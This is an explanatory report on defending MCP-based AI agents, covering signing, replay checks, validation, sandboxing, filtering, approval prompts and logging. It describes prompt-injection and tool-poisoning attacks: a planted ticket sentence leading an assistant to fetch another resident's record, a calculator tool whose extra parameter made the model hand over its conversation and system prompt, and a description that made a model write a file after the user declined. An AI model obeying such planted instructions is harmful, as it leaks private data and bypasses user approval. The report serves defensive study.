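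Another approach is to tell the model to limit itself. *OverAct* (2026), which studies agents that do more than the user asked, tests several such instructions. One lists the tools the agent may use, another tells it to access the minimum data necessary, and a third tells it to ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous. They might reduce an agent's own mistakes, and a clarifying question could help the user define the task, but they can't replace a permission that code enforces.

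For routine work, the office can write one general rule instead of a new permission for each ticket. When an employee opens a ticket, the tracker could supply the account of the resident who filed it, and the database could permit only the records linked to that account. A request for record 2291 would then fail unless the record belongs to that resident. The rule uses the office's own data and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the ticket.

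That rule would not work if an employee asked the assistant to find out why permit decisions had slowed down, because it might need hundreds of records that nobody could list in advance. The office could then grant broad read access for an hour but give the assistant no tool that sends anything outside the office. The assistant might still read records it didn't need, but an attacker would have no direct way to receive them.

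## How are MCP messages signed, and what does signing prevent?

The records database applies a scoped permission to whatever request reaches it. If a program between the client and the database changes the record number from one permitted record to another, the database can't detect the change. Signing the request adds a cryptographic value that shows which key was used and whether the request has changed since. Signing can reveal altered, forged and repeated messages, but it doesn't stop a harmful request from the genuine client.

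### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Remote MCP connections normally use TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, which protects data only between the two ends of one connection. If the city office puts a gateway between its assistant and the records database, there are two TLS connections. An attacker who controls the gateway can replace 1180 with 2291, and both connections will still look intact.

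If the client signs a request, the gateway can't alter it unnoticed, because it doesn't have the client's key. The gateway can still read the request, so it can still enforce an allow list. The NSA points out that MCP can't enforce or verify encryption, and suggests putting signatures inside the JSON so that they stay with the message through every intermediary.

Messages between a host and a local server don't use TLS. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signing layer for MCP that would also work on these messages. Signing them would probably add little protection, since an attacker who can alter messages inside the user's computer can often reach the signing key as well.

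Signing can also interfere with a gateway's legitimate work. Some gateways add a server identifier to each tool's name and remove it before forwarding a call. If the client signed the longer name, the server's signature check would fail. The gateway could sign the changed message with its own key, but the server would then have to trust the gateway again. A gateway that removes unlisted tools from a `tools/list` response also breaks a signature over the whole response, although separate signatures on each tool remain valid.

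### Messages, descriptions, packages and returned state

A vendor that advertises "signed" MCP connections could mean any of four things:

| Signed item | Signer | What the check can reveal | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The client, or the server for its results | An intermediary changed 1180 to 2291 | A harmful call from the genuine client |
| Tool description | The server's operator or the tool's author | Somebody without the key changed the text | A poisoned description that its author signed |
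| Software package | The publisher | Somebody altered the download | Malicious code that the publisher included |
| Returned state | The server, for its own later use | The client changed the details of a paused task | An old copy, unless it expires |

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the server publish a signed record for each tool, containing a hash of the tool's definition, its version, the time, and a hash of the other software the tool depends on. Before each call, the client verifies the signature, compares the definition with the approved one, checks the dependencies, and confirms that the version number hasn't gone down. Without the version check, an attacker could bring back a definition that the developer had withdrawn because of a flaw, since its signature would still be valid.

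A signature check alone accepts any change to a description that the publisher signs, whereas pinning the description's hash blocks every change until someone reviews it. Relying on signatures spares reviewers from approving each spelling correction, but it also lets the publisher replace a harmless description with a harmful one. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server's operator could have signed both versions.

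Signed descriptions are more useful when the attacker is not the server's operator. In a scenario from *MCP-38*, a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker takes it over and rewrites the description of its `read_file` tool to steal login keys. A signature check would reveal the change, provided the signing key was not on that server.

A package signature doesn't cover code that the program fetches after installation. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that loads its main functions from an outside network each time it runs. Whoever controls that network can change what the server does without altering the signed package.

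The July 2026 revision removed the sessions in which a server remembered each client. A server may instead give the client a state object that describes an unfinished task, and the client returns it when the task resumes. Developers can sign this object too, because a dishonest client could change it before returning it. For example, if the records server pauses a lookup until a supervisor approves it, the state might contain the record number and a field for the supervisor's decision, and the client could change either one.

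Zavodchik and colleagues warn that attackers could alter such objects, or guess predictable task identifiers, to take over another user's task. The specification tells developers to verify the objects' integrity but does not prescribe a method.

Signing the state is easier than signing messages because the same server signs it and later checks it, so the server can use a secret key that it never shares. The state should also name the user and an expiry time, or an attacker could return another person's state unaltered. If the client shouldn't be able to read the contents, the server also has to encrypt them, because a signature doesn't hide them.

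### Signing and checking one call

A signed lookup of record 1180 could look like this. The `signing` field is an illustration, not part of MCP, and the example leaves out `_meta` and shortens the times and random values:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "records_lookup",
    "arguments": { "record": 1180 }
  },
  "signing": {
    "key": "city-assistant-7",
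    "recipient": "https://records.example/mcp",
    "issued": "10:00:00",
    "expires": "10:01:00",
    "number": "f3a9c1...",
    "signature": "b81e07..."
  }
}
```

The client first adds the key's identifier, the recipient, the two times and a nonce (a long random number that it will use only once) to the message. It then converts everything except the signature into a fixed sequence of bytes, signs those bytes and adds the signature to the message.

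The fixed sequence is necessary because programs can write the same JSON in different ways. In Sharif's example, JavaScript writes the value 1.0 as `1` and Python writes it as `1.0`. The values are equal but the bytes differ, so an unaltered message would fail the check. Sharif's design uses RFC 8785, a published convention that sets details such as the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers.

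When the message arrives, the records database makes five checks:

1. It looks up the key and refuses the message if the key is unknown or revoked.
2. It rebuilds the fixed sequence of bytes and verifies the signature.
3. It confirms that the recipient is its own address.
4. It compares the two times with its clock.
5. It confirms that it has not seen the number before, and records it.

After that, it still has to decide whether the caller may look up record 1180.

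The recipient check prevents one server from reusing a message on another. If the assistant signs its calls to every server with the same key, a malicious ticket tracker could forward a call it received to the records database, where the signature would still be valid. The database should verify a message's signature before recording its number, or an outsider could fill the database's memory with made-up numbers. It should also look up and record the number in a single operation, or two copies of a message arriving at the same moment could both pass.

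Designs differ in the kind of key they use. With an HMAC, the client and server share a secret key, so either can compute it. With a digital signature, the client signs with a private key and the server verifies with a public key, which can't produce new signatures. Sharif uses digital signatures. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies an HMAC, as does *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which proposes an MCP extension called AttestMCP.

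An HMAC is fast, but if the office gives its gateway the shared key to check messages, the gateway can also alter them and compute a new HMAC. An HMAC also can't settle a dispute between client and server about who wrote a message, since either could have written it.

### Catching a repeated request

In the example above, the client signs the request at 10:00:00 and it expires 60 seconds later. The two computers' clocks may differ slightly, so the database allows a tolerance of 5 seconds. An attacker who has captured the request sends one copy after 40 seconds and another after 90:

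| Arrival | Signature | Time | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, after 1 second | Valid | Current | New | Accept |
| Copy, after 40 seconds | Valid | Current | Already used | Refuse |
| Copy, after 90 seconds | Valid | Expired | No longer needed | Refuse |

The expiry time keeps the list of used numbers short. After 65 seconds, the clock check rejects any copy of a message, so the database can delete that message's number. At 200 messages a second, the database stores about 200 × 65 = 13,000 numbers. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 416 kilobytes, excluding storage overhead. If every client's clock ran 5 seconds fast, a message could remain acceptable for 70 seconds after it arrived, and the database would need room for 14,000 numbers.

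If the list of used numbers is too short, a copied message could be accepted while it is still valid. In AttestMCP, a message is valid for 30 seconds and the client stores the last 1,000 numbers from each server, which is enough for about 33 messages a second. At 200 a second, the client would drop each number after 5 seconds, and a copy of the message could be accepted for the remaining 25. These lists protect the client against repeated messages from a server. The server needs its own list to stop somebody repeating a lookup or an email request.

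A longer validity period tolerates slower networks and less accurate clocks but requires more memory. The *MCPS Developer Guide*, which accompanies software for Sharif's design, describes a five-minute window. At 200 messages a second, that means storing at least 60,000 numbers.

Large services run on several machines, and a copy may reach a different machine from the original, so the machines have to share their list. The July revision lets any machine answer a request without a stored session, but replay protection still requires some shared storage.

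Later descriptions of AttestMCP handle this less clearly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the value as

```text
HMAC(session key, session || tool || hash(arguments))
```

where `||` joins the items together with their lengths, so that no two different combinations produce the same text. The value changes if anybody alters the tool or the arguments. But the formula includes no time or single-use number, so two identical calls in one session have the same value. A server that checked only this value would accept a copy until the session ended.

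Replay protection can't distinguish an attacker's copy from a legitimate retry. Suppose the email server sends the reply to the resident but its confirmation gets lost. If the client repeats the request with the same number, the server refuses it, and the client doesn't learn whether the email went out. If the client signs a new request with a new number, the resident may receive two emails. The NSA says that binding messages to time and context should prevent such "unintended re-execution errors". The client also needs to send an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the server can return the earlier result instead of sending the email again.

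An attacker on the path can also delay the original request. If the database first receives it after 50 seconds, every check still passes. The expiry time only limits the delay, and a signature can't prevent an attacker from discarding the message.

### Who holds the keys

The records database can verify the assistant's signature only if it can identify the assistant's public key. In a small deployment, an administrator can copy the key into the database's settings. In a larger organisation, the registry of agents that the joint guidance recommends could hold the keys. If the database belonged to another agency, the office and the agency would have to agree on who vouches for the keys.

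On the web, certificate authorities sign certificates that link a key to a name. For MCP, Maloyan and Namiot considered a single central authority, a group of authorities, and a system in which users vouch for each other. They chose the group, in which platform vendors such as Anthropic and JetBrains would each run an authority and recognise the others' certificates. A company would prove it controls its domain name. An open-source developer would link the certificate to a package registry account, and the authority would check the developer's identity.

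Sharif's design lets an organisation run its own authority. It ranks identities from level 0 to level 4 according to who has checked them. An identity that an agent issues to itself counts as level 0, whatever level it claims. At level 3, the authority must have confirmed that the agent's operator controls its stated web address. Level 4 also requires a security audit of the agent and a live check that nobody has revoked its identity.

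To ease the transition, AttestMCP by default accepts servers that don't sign their messages, but with a warning. An attacker between the client and server could exploit this by removing signatures, so the client remembers which servers have presented valid credentials and warns the user if they stop. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that this doesn't protect a user who first installs a malicious server that never claimed to sign. An office that follows deny-by-default would choose AttestMCP's strict mode, which refuses every unsigned server, but it could then connect only to servers that support the extension.

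Replay checks don't help if somebody steals a private key, because the thief can sign new requests with the current time and new one-time numbers. The owner has to revoke the key and tell everyone who relies on it. Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities revoke a compromised key within 4 hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise, with status information refreshed every hour. Even if the authorities met the emergency target, the thief could look up records for several hours.

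Organisations can make a signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes signed tool manifests and a log of their use, assumes such a device. The scheme's guarantees cover forgery, tampering and replay, but not a fully compromised runtime. An intruder on the assistant's computer may not be able to copy the key, but could use the device to sign a request. Giving each agent its own key limits the damage, because the organisation can revoke one agent's key without stopping the other agents.

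### Which standards exist

MCP itself does not appear to define a signature for its messages, and the July revision does not require one in each request's `_meta` field. Zavodchik and colleagues, writing about the release candidate, warn that the `_meta` fields are unsigned, so a server must not rely on them to decide what a client may do.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a security extension to MCP for deciding whether to admit a server, and its author has submitted a companion proposal, number 2809, to the MCP project. The extension relies on other software to continuously monitor servers for changes after admission.

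Two general standards-track specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) already cover part of the problem. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) lets a sender sign selected parts of a web request, such as its address and headers. The signature can also cover the body if the sender includes a hash of the body in a signed header. For MCP, this means one signature can protect both the record number in the body and the tool's name in the new headers. But the standard works only over HTTP, and a gateway that changes a signed part invalidates the signature.

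The other standard, DPoP (RFC 9449), makes a stolen token less useful by tying it to a private key. The client proves with each request that it has the key, so someone who finds the assistant's token in a log can't use it without that key. The proof covers the web address and the type of HTTP request, which are the same for every MCP call to a given server, but not the request's contents. A gateway could therefore change 1180 to 2291 and forward the client's genuine proof.

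Sharif's draft proposes signing the MCP message itself, but it has no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, which in March 2026 listed this one as an individual submission with no publication stream or responsible area director. Drafts last at most six months, and this version was due to expire on 14 September. Version 01 in the IETF's series describes the same four parts: agent identities, signed messages, signed tool definitions and replay protection.

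Other drafts cover related problems. One IETF draft on discovering MCP servers specifies an optional signature on a server's manifest, with the keys published through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The IETF draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) defines a format for recording that a particular system permitted or refused a tool call. An auditor could verify the receipt later without contacting the system that issued it. The receipt would help the city office establish which gateway allowed a request, but not whether the gateway should have allowed it.

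Until one of these designs becomes common, an organisation that demanded signatures from public MCP servers would usually be unable to use them.

### When a harmful request has a valid signature

In the city office, the planted sentence leads the model to request record 2291. The client adds the recipient, the time and a new number as usual, then signs the request. The request passes the database's checks for a trusted key, unchanged bytes and a current time because the genuine client sent it. The signature identifies the client but not the person who wanted the record.

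The signature can still help an investigator afterwards. If the gateway's log and the database's log show different record numbers, the signed message shows which one the client sent. The investigator could then rule out an altered message and look for the cause in the conversation.

An employee's signature on the approval would be stronger evidence than the client's signature on the call. The host could display "look up record 1180" and have the employee sign exactly that action with their own key. A request for record 2291 would then have no matching approval. This resembles the joint guidance's advice on signing commands, but it would interrupt the employee at every lookup, and they might start approving out of habit.

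Signed claims can also be false. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that describes itself in the `_meta` field as an authenticated administrator. If the client signed that field, the server would know which client had made the claim, but it would still have to check the claim against its own records.

The same limit applies to software. Sharif writes that signing a tool "proves WHO authored it", not that the tool is safe. For example, releases of XZ, a widely used compression program, contained a hidden backdoor but had valid signatures from the maintainer.

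Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested whether signed MCP tools could still leak data. They built a tool that extracts text from documents as advertised, but secretly keeps material from earlier calls and adds it to the next request to its permitted text-recognition service. In one case, a salary sheet from the personnel department went out with an invoice. The host verified the publisher's signature and had pinned the publisher's key, yet the tool leaked data in all three trials. Another signed version, which sent data straight to an unlisted address, also succeeded every time when the signature was the only protection.

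Three trials are few, but the outcome doesn't depend on chance the way an attack on a language model does. The publisher signed the release with the hidden code in it, so the signature covers that code like the rest of the program.

Some researchers use attestation to check what software a remote server is running. The server's computer produces signed evidence about its software, and a separate verifier assesses it. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) tests a system that issues short-lived permissions based on that assessment. The complete system blocked all 190 attacks it was meant to block and allowed all 30 legitimate requests.

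The result depended on how recently the verifier had assessed the server. The system can save time by reusing an assessment, but an attacker could then change the software before the next one. When the system reused assessments for half a second, it blocked 60% of the attacks that exploited this interval, and at five seconds it blocked none. Even a fresh assessment can establish only which program is running, so software like the leaking text tool would pass if the verifier had approved it.

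### How much signing achieved in tests

The NSA's sheet cites two papers that test signatures as part of a larger defence, though it cites them for the threats they describe and not in support of its advice on signing. One is Maloyan and Namiot's paper on AttestMCP. The other, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), has since changed its title to *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*. Their main results are:

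| Measure | No added defence | Signing alone | All defences together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot: attacks that succeeded | 52.8% | Not tested | 12.4% |
| Jamshidi and colleagues: trials with an unsafe tool call | 36% | 29% | 15% |
| Jamshidi and colleagues: tool poisoning attacks blocked | 41.2% | 47.0% | 72.2% |
| Jamshidi and colleagues: legitimate tasks completed | 93.5% | 91.8% | 78.4% |

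Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since replaced all three. They adapted 710 scenarios from two existing benchmarks and wrote the other 137. In the scenarios, the attacker either controls one of the servers or plants text in data that a server retrieves.

Besides signing messages and checking for replays, AttestMCP requires certificates that state what a server may do, marks text from servers so that the client can tell it from the user's own, and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. The researchers did not test these protections separately, so it's unclear how much of the fall from 52.8% to 12.4% came from signing.

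Other figures in the paper suggest that signing contributed little. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded in 61.3% of cases without AttestMCP and 8.7% with it. In a separate comparison, Maloyan and Namiot banned data transfers between servers, and the success rate was also 8.7%. AttestMCP asks the user about transfers instead of banning them all, but the researchers assumed that users would review each question carefully, and a user who refuses every harmful transfer gives the same protection as a ban. Maloyan and Namiot credit isolating servers and marking text for the largest reductions.

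The signatures also had little to detect, because none of the four attack categories in the results consists of messages that an intermediary altered or repeated. If a server signs a malicious result with a valid certificate, the HMAC matches. The paper attributes most of the remaining successful attacks to planted text in legitimately retrieved content, a problem it considers impossible to solve at the protocol level. It reports no attacks on AttestMCP itself.

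AttestMCP delayed each message by a median of 8.3 milliseconds on first contact and 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the server's certificate. Computing the HMAC took about 0.3 milliseconds. A model's response typically takes between half a second and two seconds, so users would not notice the delay.

Jamshidi and colleagues measured signing on its own, but they signed tool descriptions, not messages. They gave GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 six office tools, such as one that searches internal documents and one that sends email, and then made small changes to the tools' descriptions. For example, they added to the email tool's description that it would include "relevant user and organizational context". Their other defences were a second model that looks for suspicious wording and fixed rules that block risky patterns.

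Signing alone reduced unsafe tool calls from 36% to 29% of trials, a third of the reduction that the full set of defences achieved. The model that reads descriptions, used alone, reduced them to 22%. But it also blocked more legitimate work, with 81.2% of legitimate tasks completed, compared with 91.8% for signing. This trade-off is expected because a signature check doesn't judge wording. It therefore seldom rejects a legitimate tool, but it also accepts a poisoned description that its author has signed.

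A signature check should reject any description changed after approval by someone without the key. Yet in a stress test with all the defences in place, 15% of attacks that changed a description after approval still led to an unsafe call. Some changed descriptions may have carried a valid signature, or the test may have applied the check differently than a strict host would. The figure therefore doesn't reliably show how well a correctly configured check would work.

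In the tool poisoning test, the average response time rose from 4.83 seconds without defences to 5.07 seconds with signing and 6.45 seconds with all defences. The 0.24 seconds added with signing probably come mostly from variation between model responses, which often differed by several seconds in these experiments. Verifying one signature takes a tiny fraction of 0.24 seconds.

A later experiment, in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), found a case where the signature was necessary. It tested a system that labels data with its origin, attaches an HMAC to each label, and keeps a trusted ledger of where each item came from. Without the HMAC, the system still blocked attacks within one organisation, because the program making the decision could check the ledger. But a remote program without access to the ledger accepted a forged label sent through an untrusted intermediary.

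When the origin tracking was removed and the HMAC kept, the system still rejected forged labels, but an attacker could take a genuine label from an unrelated tool and attach it to other data. The system accepted the label because its HMAC was valid. For the city office, signatures would matter most if another agency ran the records database and could check only the message itself. If the office ran the database too, its own records of where the number 2291 came from would be more useful.

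## What do the other recommended controls prevent?

The NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more familiar protections against flaws in a server's code and permitted requests that don't make sense, which deny-by-default, scoping and signing don't address. These protections are parameter validation, sandboxing, output filtering, human approval, logging and patching. Parameter validation and patching mainly stop attacks on program code. Filters and approval prompts can also catch harmful requests that the code would carry out correctly, such as the lookup of record 2291, but only if software or a person recognises the harm.

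### Parameter validation

Parameter validation means checking a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. The city office's records server could use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "record": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 9999 }
  },
  "required": ["record"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It would give these results:

| Arguments | Result | Reason |
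|---|---|---|
| `{"record": "1180; delete all"}` | Refuse | The value is text, not a whole number |
| `{}` | Refuse | The record number is missing |
| `{"record": 1180, "format": "full"}` | Refuse | The schema has no `format` field |
| `{"record": 1180}` | Accept | The argument is well formed |
| `{"record": 2291}` | Accept | The argument is well formed |

Rejecting arguments that don't match a tool's schema can stop command injection, in which an attacker hides a command in an argument and careless code runs it. If the schema requires a whole number, the argument can't contain a command. But an email body has to be free text, so a schema can do little more than limit its length, and the developer has to make sure the code never treats it as a command.

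The schema accepts record 2291 because the number itself is valid. The NSA wants validation to consider the context of a call as well. In its example, an attacker changes a mathematics tool's `context` parameter to make the tool read or write files, while the sum and its answer still look valid. In the city office, the relevant context is which resident filed the ticket, and checking the record number against that resident's account would amount to scoping.

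Validation also depends on who wrote the schema. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, generates a tool's schema from the parameters in the server's code, as Beretta, Carlock and Pease explain, writing for the software company Elastic. A malicious developer can therefore add a parameter, and any call that fills it in will pass validation.

In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, Pearcy (2025) describes how the security company HiddenLayer tested this with a tool that adds two numbers. The researchers gave the tool an extra parameter named `conversation_history`. Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled it with the conversation so far, although the addition didn't require it. With other parameter names, the model supplied the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and the results of earlier calls to other servers. The tool could then send all of this to an outside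 address. Pearcy gives no success rate and notes that the model didn't always respond the same way.

In HiddenLayer's experiment, the messages were well formed and the attacker was the tool's author, although the NSA cites the work as a case in which "malformed MCP messages" let attackers run arbitrary commands. Stricter checks on arguments would not have helped. A reviewer who read the schema before approving the tool would have been more likely to catch the attack, because a calculator does not need the conversation as input.

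Pearcy recommends that hosts refuse to run tools with unused parameters. This would be hard to enforce for a remote server, because the host normally can't inspect its code. It also wouldn't block a tool that sends the conversation to an attacker, since that tool uses the parameter containing the conversation.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a program can do even after an attacker takes it over, because the operating system enforces the limits. The NSA names AppContainers for Windows, along with seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux, which are used on Linux. Seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system, and AppArmor and SELinux restrict the files and other resources it can use.

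Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the city office's records server and can run code inside it. A strict sandbox would have these effects:

| Limit | What the attacker can't do | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read other programs' credentials or change their files | Read the server's own settings, including its database password |
| Processes | Start a command shell or another program | Run code inside the records server |
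| Network | Connect to other office computers or to an outside address | Query the records database |

The records server needs the database, so the sandbox has to leave that connection open. The attacker can then look up any record the server's password gives access to. A sandbox can also cap processor time and memory, which prevents one overloaded server from stopping everything else on the computer.

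A sandbox protects against a flaw only if the flawed program runs inside it. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) promotes the company's containers, a form of sandbox, for running MCP servers. But Docker acknowledges that containers don't prevent the flaw in mcp-remote, a connection program discussed below, because mcp-remote runs directly on the user's computer. Docker's product avoids the flaw by replacing mcp-remote rather than sandboxing it.

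Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. If administrators respond by granting broad access in advance, the sandbox protects less. Neither the NSA nor Docker reports a trial of sandboxed MCP servers, so the argument for sandboxing relies mainly on how the operating system enforces the limits.

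### Output filtering

An output filter checks what one tool returns before the model or another tool uses it. The NSA recommends simple checks, such as length limits and scans for forbidden keywords, along with software that detects prompt injection. The simple checks are predictable but easy to evade. The planted sentence about record 2291, for example, is short and needs no suspicious words, because residents may have good reason to mention a second record.

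Prompt-injection detectors try to judge the meaning of the text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested how well they cope with data that differs from their training data:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8% of planted instructions | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% of malicious text | 82.4% |
| Llama model, most cautious wording | 11% of planted instructions | 1.4% |
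| Llama model, most suspicious wording | 93% of planted instructions | 18.9% |

The last two rows come from the same general-purpose model with differently worded instructions. If the city office's tools returned 1,000 harmless results in a day, ProtectAI's detector would flag about 42 of them and Deepset's about 824. Deepset's detector would flag too many harmless results for the office to use it, and ProtectAI's would miss most attacks. The paper's own detector, which reads the internal activity of a language model, did better, catching 68.2% of planted instructions while flagging 3.5% of harmless text.

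A detector's results in one setting may not carry over to another. *MUZZLE* (2026) used an automated search to find planted text that works against web-browsing agents, then ran several detectors on 817 browser states containing such text. Most detected little, although all had scored almost perfectly in their developers' evaluations. The second version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged more than 98% of harmless states. An organisation therefore needs to test a detector on its own tickets and records before relying on it.

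The search in *MUZZLE* adapted its attack text to the agents but not to the detectors, which were tested on the text afterwards. Attackers who also adapt to the defence succeed more often. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two such tests from 2025. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%, and Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences.

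*Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes both results to attackers who could study a model's internal calculations or the defence's decisions. A resident who files a ticket would normally see neither. But if the city office used a freely available detector, an attacker could download a copy and practise on it. Even without a copy, an attacker can adapt by trial and error, as the PIGuard tests showed.

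The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say only that input controls, including these filters, can "partially mitigate" common risks. The NSA's warning about immature MCP security proxies applies especially where they handle sensitive data. A proxy must read every record that passes through it to inspect the assistant's results, so a flaw in the proxy could expose private data.

### Human approval

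The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead, as with the system resets, outgoing connections and record deletions mentioned earlier. Organisations should identify other actions that need approval by assessing each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

When an action needs approval, the host displays it and waits for an answer. This could stop the lookup of record 2291, because an employee may know that the record belongs to someone else. Maryland relies partly on these approvals, and Bhatt's card tells staff to read prompts carefully and decline any that are unclear.

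Many users don't read permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding assistant's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

A controlled test reported by the software blog Hyrax provides stronger evidence. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143 of them (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate didn't decline over the session. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many users.

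Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. If the employee in the city office approved a plan before the assistant read the ticket, the plan would not reveal the attack.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

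*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect pressure to deliver work as well as fatigue, so they aren't evidence of trust. It recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible and carry a stronger warning when it isn't.

Even an attentive employee may lack the information needed to judge a prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a prompt that reads "look up record 2291" doesn't show whose record it is or that the request came from the resident's ticket. Including both facts would make it much easier to judge. The office might do best with a single prompt before the reply goes out, showing the reply's full text and the owner of each record it uses.

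An attacker may also get around the approval prompt. Pearcy gives an example in which a tool's description included an instruction for the model to write a file if the user declined the call. When the user declined, the model wrote the file through another server without a further approval prompt. A host can prevent this by asking the user to approve every risky call, even if they have just declined another one.

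An approval prompt shown at the time of a call also comes too late to keep a poisoned tool description out of the model's context, a weakness that Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls "line jumping". The user can still refuse a resulting harmful call if the host shows a prompt.

### Logging

The NSA wants organisations to log every tool and model call. Across its advice, it asks for these details:

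- the exact parameters of the call
- the identities involved
- a hash of the result, where feasible
- the sequence of actions across sessions
- the source of a request, from its HTTP headers where available
- anomalies such as repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisation

A log would show that the assistant looked up records 1180 and 2291 while handling the same ticket. The office could then find out which reply contained the second record, who received it and whom to warn. The hash would let an investigator confirm that a saved copy of the result is genuine, without the log having to contain the private record.

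Logging does not block the lookup, because it only records the call. The resident may already have the reply by the time anyone reads the log entry.

Monitoring software can shorten the delay by searching the logs for unusual activity. Pearcy suggests looking for parameters with names like `conversation_history`. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such a rule could stop the next harmful call, but usually not the one that triggered it.

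The agencies also warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find. Some tools act outside the monitored system, so their actions may not appear in the logs. The agencies advise running agents where they have no write access to logs, to stop a compromised agent from hiding its actions. Bhatt requires central, tamper-resistant logs for Maryland's remote servers but not for its local ones. An attacker who takes over a local server could erase the evidence if the log is on the same machine and the server can write to it.

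### Patching, inventory and network scanning

Two flaws published in mid-2025 show what patching can prevent. The first, CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, a testing tool with a web interface and a proxy that can start programs on the developer's computer. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who was sending it requests. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication and lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

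Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that if a developer visited a malicious website while the Inspector was running, the site could use the developer's browser to send a command to the Inspector's proxy. The attack didn't involve a language model, so filters on tool results and prompts for tool calls would not have stopped it. The fix requires a secret token for each session and rejects requests from unapproved websites.

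Patching can't protect developers before a fix exists. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. The public database entry didn't appear until 13 June, so attackers who found the flaw before then could have used it against developers who had no warning.

A developer may also have several copies of the Inspector, because some projects install their own. Updating only the main copy leaves the others vulnerable, so the organisation's inventory has to list each one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations buying agent systems consult software bills of materials, which list a product's components. These lists can reveal a vulnerable component that the buyer didn't install directly.

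The second flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, which lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog, the software company that discovered the flaw, explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) that a malicious server could supply a false login address containing a command. When mcp-remote tried to open the address, it ran the command on the user's computer. An attacker could run any command on Windows, but JFrog demonstrated only a more limited attack on macOS and Linux.

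The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. An allow list would have blocked an unapproved malicious server, but not an approved server that an attacker had taken over. An attacker on the local network could also exploit the flaw if the user connected without encryption.

Version pinning can delay patching. If the allow list permits only mcp-remote 0.1.15, which is vulnerable, it will block the fixed version until somebody changes the entry. An organisation that pins versions therefore needs a quick way to approve security updates.

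The NSA recommends comparing successive network scans because servers can change ports. Lumelsky found copies of MCP Inspector exposed to the internet, which shows that such searches can find real weaknesses, but he gives no count. A network scan won't find a local server that communicates only through standard input and output, because such a server opens no port. To find one, the organisation has to check the software on each computer.

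### Did the mcp-remote flaw compromise 437,000 environments?

Bhatt writes in Maryland's card that CVE-2025-6514 "compromised 437,000+ environments". JFrog's report doesn't support this. It gives no number of downloads or victims, and neither does the media alert JFrog (2025) issued the same day.

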